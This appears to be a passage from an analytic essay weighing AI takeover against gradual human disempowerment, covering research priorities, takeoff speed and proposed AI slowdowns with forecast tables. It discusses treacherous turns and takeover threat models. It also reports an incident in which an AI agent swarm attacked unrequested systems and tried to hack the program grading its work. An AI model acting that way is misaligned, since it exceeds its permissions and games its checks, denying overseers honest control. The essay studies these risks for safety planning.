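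We can't tell from the eleven people in the table how common each pattern is, because they became known for arguing about these dangers and many of them influenced each other. Suppose that five people expect a fast takeoff and put takeover first, while three expect a slow one and put gradual disempowerment first. If views on speed and rank were unrelated, a match this exact would occur by chance only once in 56 times. But if the three had developed their views together, as Duvenaud, Kulveit and Krueger partly did when they co-wrote a paper, it might be fairer to count them as one person. The same match would then occur by chance once in six times, making it much weaker evidence that the views are related.

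A single case can still disprove a general claim. Davidson's reasoning shows that someone can expect a fast takeoff and put takeover first for another reason, though it doesn't show how many researchers reason as he does.

Surveys about timelines, such as the 2023 survey of AI researchers, can't show this either, because the dates can shift without changing the length of the window. A more useful survey would have each researcher rank the two dangers twice, first assuming a one-year takeoff and then a ten-year one. It would also need to specify whether rule by a few people counts as gradual disempowerment. Researchers who gave the same ranking both times would be basing it on something other than takeoff speed.

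## What the order of the risks means for effort now

Two people who agree that the danger of takeover comes first can still disagree about what anyone should work on this year. The value of extra work on a danger depends on four things:

- how likely the danger is;
- how much of it the work could remove;
- how much of the same work other people will do anyway;
- how much of the benefit people would lose by starting later.

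The order of the dangers doesn't settle how to divide effort between them now. A takeover would make preparation for later dangers useless, but that only justifies discounting the preparation by the chance of takeover. Such preparation keeps 70% of its value if that chance is 30%, and 10% if the chance is 90%, the figure Byrnes gave for disaster.

Equally likely dangers can also merit very different amounts of effort. In the table, which uses invented numbers, each danger has a 10% chance of happening, and a new research team could reduce either risk by a hundredth of its size. The last row is the product of the four rows above it.

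| | Takeover | Gradual disempowerment, if work can wait | Gradual disempowerment, if it can't |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chance of the danger | 10% | 10% | 10% |
| Share of it the team could remove | 1% | 1% | 1% |
| Chance that nobody else would do the work in time | 80% | 40% | 40% |
| Share of the benefit lost by waiting | 90% | 30% | 90% |
| Gain from starting now, in percentage points | 0.072 | 0.012 | 0.036 |

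If work on gradual disempowerment can wait, a team that starts work on takeover now does six times as much good as a team that starts on gradual disempowerment. If that work can't wait, the takeover team does twice as much good, and someone who thought gradual disempowerment twice as likely as takeover would value the two teams equally.

Even a sixfold difference wouldn't justify putting every team on takeover, because the first teams take the most useful projects. If each new takeover team achieved half as much as the one before, the fourth would gain 0.009 points, less than the first team on gradual disempowerment would.

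### Whether work on gradual disempowerment can wait

Davidson thinks most work on gradual disempowerment can wait, because people could respond to it as it happened, whereas powerful AI systems or people would be working to make a takeover or a coup succeed. People would understand gradual disempowerment much better once it had started, and they could use AI to fight it, as long as the AI wasn't severely misaligned. If everyone were losing control, everyone would have a strong reason to fix the problem.

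He gives one possible fix for people's dependence on state payments. The state could tax AI, give everyone a sum of money, and require them by law to invest it and spend only the returns. People would then have their own incomes and wouldn't rely on the state to renew its generosity every year. This scheme needs a rich AI economy to tax, so there may be little to gain from starting it now, but it also needs a government that still answers to its citizens by then.

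Kulveit and colleagues doubt that people will keep the means to respond as the problem becomes more obvious. They expect companies that profit from replacing people to spend some of their growing wealth on influencing law and public opinion.

Duvenaud compares people to monkeys who live in a valuable forest beside a human city. Some monkeys have human representatives who argue honestly for their interests. The representatives can see what is happening, but they can't make money as well as humans who work only for themselves, so they become a small and fairly powerless group. The government and private companies keep bidding for the forest or taxing it. Even the monkeys with index funds eventually have to sell, and then go broke paying rent.

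The monkeys with index funds are in much the same position as the citizens in Davidson's scheme. They go broke if their investments grow more slowly than their rent. If people own most of the AI economy, as Davidson expects, their investments could keep up. Duvenaud admits that his comparison is complicated, but it shows how people could receive honest warnings and still be unable to act on them.

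Some laws would also be much harder to pass later, such as a rule that a human must ultimately own every company run by AI. Davidson would want this rule unless there were strong evidence that the AI was deeply aligned. Few such companies exist to oppose it today, but later there could be thousands, with money for lawyers and lobbyists. The critic who debated AI's legal rights with Douglas agreed that society would struggle to recover such protections once it had lost them, and suggested working on them directly instead of on anything more "systemic".

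AI may also be less helpful with negotiations than Davidson hopes. When he tried to make the best case for gradual disempowerment, he noticed that two countries' AI systems might be unable to trust each other. Each would need to inspect the other's code and training data for hidden instructions, but neither country would allow that.

Davidson's argument is stronger for research than for law. In a few years researchers will have better tools and real cases to study, so they may quickly surpass much of what people could write now. Laws about ownership, voting and command of the armed forces determine who will have the power to respond later, so they are worth settling early.

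His argument also assumes that people will have years to respond. Anyone who puts takeover first because they expect a fast takeoff should hesitate to assume this, since the same rapid change could leave little time between the first clear signs of disempowerment and the point of no return.

### How to divide a small field

One commenter on *Gradual Disempowerment* proposed that between 1% and 10% of the AI safety community should work on it. The commenter estimated that spending on AI safety was less than 0.1% of spending on AI capabilities, which was itself less than 0.5% of world output. By that estimate, AI safety received less than $5 of every $1 million the world produced. The commenter argued that a group that small should work on problems that most people will never get a chance to work on.

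The clearest example is a treacherous turn, in which an AI behaves well until it can win and then suddenly acts against people. Most of the world would not recognise this problem before it killed them. Early work on gradual disempowerment would help too, but so would early work on poverty or world peace. The commenter thought that research showing gradual disempowerment was likely would be useful mainly as an argument for regulating or pausing AI before people came to depend on its benefits.

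This argument mostly depends on what other people will do anyway, and Duvenaud's experience gives some reason to doubt it. Over two years he asked many people at the leading AI companies, including founders, what a good future after AGI would look like, and almost none had thought about it in detail. The closest thing to a plan he found was a checklist by the researcher Sam Bowman, which barely covered power, the state or people's role once AI could do their work. The rest of the world may start working on gradual disempowerment when jobs disappear, but people with inside knowledge of AI weren't working on it beforehand.

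Duvenaud nevertheless doesn't want to move effort away from takeover. He has written that the risk of a treacherous turn is still underfunded in absolute terms, and that gradual disempowerment is "much less shovel-ready as a discipline", meaning it has fewer well-defined projects ready to use new money and staff. He also thinks the exact split of effort between the two may matter less than it seems, because they may need different skills and gradual disempowerment may be part of the alignment problem or an extension of it.

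A share of 1–10% is compatible with all this. A subject with few ready projects can't use half a field's budget, but a few people could change that by working out which projects would help. Economists and constitutional lawyers might be well suited to this work, and most of them wouldn't otherwise be studying treacherous turns.

### Preparing for the case with the least time

A similar argument applies to takeoff speed itself, since today's researchers would do a larger share of all the work before a fast takeoff than before a slow one. Someone who thinks a fast takeoff has a 30% chance, but that work counts for three times as much if it happens, should give it 56% of the weight in their plans:

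(0.3 × 3) / (0.3 × 3 + 0.7 × 1) = 0.56

People have made this calculation for timelines, but with unreliable inputs. One forum author used cases where powerful AI arrives between 2029 and 2036 as the baseline, tripled the importance of earlier cases, and divided the importance of later cases by three. This gave the earliest cases about 44% of the total weight. The author took the multipliers from a survey that asked a slightly different question, and warned that they might be totally wrong.

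*Short Timelines Aren't Obviously Higher-Leverage* (2026), by the research organisation Forethought, questions whether the multiplier should be above one. It uses "leverage" to mean the impact that work would have if a given timeline turned out to be correct. The usual reasons for thinking that short timelines have more leverage are that fewer people will have worked on the problem and that the risk of takeover is higher. But having fewer people and less time makes it harder to change the outcome. If work were three times as neglected in a fast takeoff but a third as likely to succeed, the two effects would cancel out.

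Forethought also points out that some work for longer timelines can't wait. New institutions, for example, take years to build, so starting on them only once a slow takeoff is under way could waste much of the extra time. Another forum author, however, expects work aimed at short timelines to remain useful if AI takes longer, and thinks work aimed at long timelines is less often useful if AI arrives sooner.

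In *Yudkowsky Contra Christiano On AI Takeoff Speeds*, Alexander concludes that the slower the takeoff someone expects, the less they should try to get every technical detail right in advance, and the more they should build the capacity to steer governments and companies. Before a fast takeoff, researchers have to prepare every necessary part of alignment theory without being able to test it on anything close to the real system, but whoever builds the first such AI can use that theory without having to persuade governments. In a slow takeoff, people can experiment as they go, but competition among many companies and states decides what happens, and nobody is in charge.

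That advice divides technical work from policy work, which isn't the same as dividing takeover from gradual disempowerment. A government that could regulate AI competently would be better prepared for both risks. The advice also treats takeoff speed as something to predict, although policy might change it.

Jurkovic (2026), in *Orienting to 1 year AGI timelines*, expects a fast takeoff and recommends policy work because of it. Jurkovic thinks the median date for superintelligence may be early 2028 if nobody intervenes. If the leading company doesn't solve alignment during the intelligence explosion, avoiding catastrophe may require a pause or a sharp slowdown within 6 to 12 months. Most non-technical people in AI safety are doing work that won't help by then, so Jurkovic wants them to lobby AI companies and the state of California, or the federal government if there is an AI incident much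 worse than any so far. A plan like this leaves almost no one working on gradual disempowerment unless the slowdown succeeds and creates more time for it.

Christiano argued in 2018 that a slow takeoff was likely. *Quickly, There's No Time* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reports that he now thinks AI could take over within 6 to 12 months and has called for a pause until alignment and security are much better.

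### Choosing to slow down

Many people who build AI want the option of going slower. In July 2026, 1,386 employees of leading AI companies signed *Pacing the Frontier*, which asked the US government to support an international effort to develop the tools for slowing down. They said that no company or country wants to slow down alone, and that the world has no way to slow everyone down together.

Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, took up the idea that September in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026). He thought a slowdown had made little sense in 2023, when AI was too weak to teach researchers much about dangerous systems. He compared studying it then to studying human psychology by experimenting on bacteria. He wrote that current models are far more informative and that an extra year or two before AI reaches critical abilities could greatly reduce the risk if researchers used the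 time to improve alignment.

Amodei had become convinced partly because AI was speeding up AI research, and partly because of an incident involving OpenAI and Hugging Face. A swarm of AI agents attacked systems that nobody had asked them to attack and tried to hack the program grading their work. He feared that an equally misaligned but more capable swarm could take over much of the internet within 6 to 12 months.

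His follow-up in November, *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), proposes a law against letting AI improve itself without limit. Companies have used AI for years to make their chips' calculations more efficient or to write code that filters data. At the other extreme, a model could build its successor, which would build the next one, with no human involved or able to understand the result. Amodei calls this "full" recursive self-improvement and thinks no company should do it. An outright ban would have to specify where between these extremes to begin. He instead suggests a waiting period of 60 to 90 days before a company could use a significantly more capable new model to improve future models.

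Anthropic will try a 14-day version voluntarily. It has also delayed pretraining its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January. *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026) quotes Amodei calling the delay very substantial in a race where leading US companies are rarely more than a few months apart.

Forecasters expect these measures to have modest effects. *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"* (Lifland, 2026) gives the AI Futures Project's median estimates, and *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days* (Gould and Bostock, 2026) uses the same group's takeoff model to estimate the delay to superintelligence.

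| Measure | Delay to full automation of AI research | Delay to AI that can do nearly all white-collar work | Delay to superintelligence |
|---|---|---|---|
| 14-day wait for every new model | 2 weeks | 4 weeks | 37 days |
| 60-day wait | About 2 months | About 3.5 months | 126 days |

Lifland estimates that waits of 60 to 90 days would delay superintelligence by 3.5 to 5 months, and the table uses the lower end of that range. The delay is longer than a single wait because the rule applies to one model after another, but it is limited because researchers can keep using the previous model, which is only slightly worse. Lifland estimates that the six-week pretraining delay would set superintelligence back by only two or three days, since Anthropic's other research continues, though he thinks the true figure is a little higher.

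None of this comes close to the extra year or two that Amodei hoped for in September. The mathematician Olle Häggström had compared the September proposal to driving through thick fog near the Grand Canyon and slowing from 90 to 50 kilometres an hour. In *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier* (2026), he changes the 50 to 85 and insists that the driver needs to stop the car.

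Amodei thinks a full stop is infeasible and undesirable, partly because authoritarian states might then build powerful AI first. Lifland would pause AI research as soon as possible and use the time to seek an international deal, resuming only if China seemed determined to race regardless. He thinks making the risk very small will take many years. Amodei writes that US companies are rarely more than 6 to 12 months ahead of Chinese ones, so the United States couldn't slow down alone for many years without losing its lead. Lifland's colleagues at the AI Futures Project proposed in July to delay superintelligence until 2040, according to Axios' *First look* (2026).

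A law could come sooner than a treaty. Democrats take control of both houses of Congress in January. The White House might still resist, according to *Anthropic CEO names 5 principles for AI rules as Democrats eye oversight* (Stanton, 2026).

### What a slowdown does to each danger

A slower takeoff gives researchers more time to prevent a takeover, but it could also give gradual disempowerment more time to become irreversible, depending on when progress slows. If it slows before AI can replace most workers, people keep their bargaining power during the delay, whereas a later slowdown means they spend that time in an economy that no longer depends on their labor.

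The estimates above suggest that a waiting period would mostly cause the first kind of delay. A 60-day wait postpones superintelligence by 126 days, but about 107 of those days pass before AI can do nearly all white-collar work, so the period between the two grows by only about 19 days. The comparison is rough, because it subtracts one median from another and because AI might be able to take over before it becomes superintelligent. But a change of three weeks would hardly affect gradual disempowerment.

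A delay of many years could matter much more. Suppose governments let AI advance until it can do most jobs and then hold it just below the level at which it could take over. If this lengthens the window from one year to three, the chance of gradual disempowerment in the earlier illustrative model rises from 2.9% to 7.8%. If the chance of takeover once AI is capable of it stays at 30%, the combined risk rises from 32% to 35%. The slowdown reduces the combined risk only if the extra two years lower the chance of takeover to below about 26%. If they cut it to 20%, the combined risk falls to 26%.

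Two extra years of work on near-superhuman systems could plausibly cut the risk of takeover by more than an eighth, so slowing down would probably be worthwhile even in this unfavourable case. Stopping earlier would be better still, since it would give researchers time without first making most workers unnecessary. But researchers would then have weaker systems to study, which can limit what they learn, as in Amodei's comparison with bacteria.

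Not everyone thinks a slow takeoff is safer overall. One forum participant tentatively preferred a long wait followed by a fast takeoff, because a slow one would keep companies under commercial pressure to deploy unsafe models for longer. Another replied that a slow takeoff would also produce early accidents, which might persuade governments and companies to be more careful. A commenter on *Short timelines and slow, continuous takeoff as the safest path to AGI* worried about any delay, because there would be more robots in homes and armies by the time powerful AI arrived.

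That last worry also applies to a pause on research, because companies would keep installing the AI they already had. Amodei's waiting period likewise restricts only how a company uses a new model in its own research. The company could still sell the model if it met other safety rules, and customers could use it to replace their staff. To protect people from both dangers, governments would have to limit how fast AI improves and also what it is allowed to control, for instance by requiring that humans command the police and armed forces.
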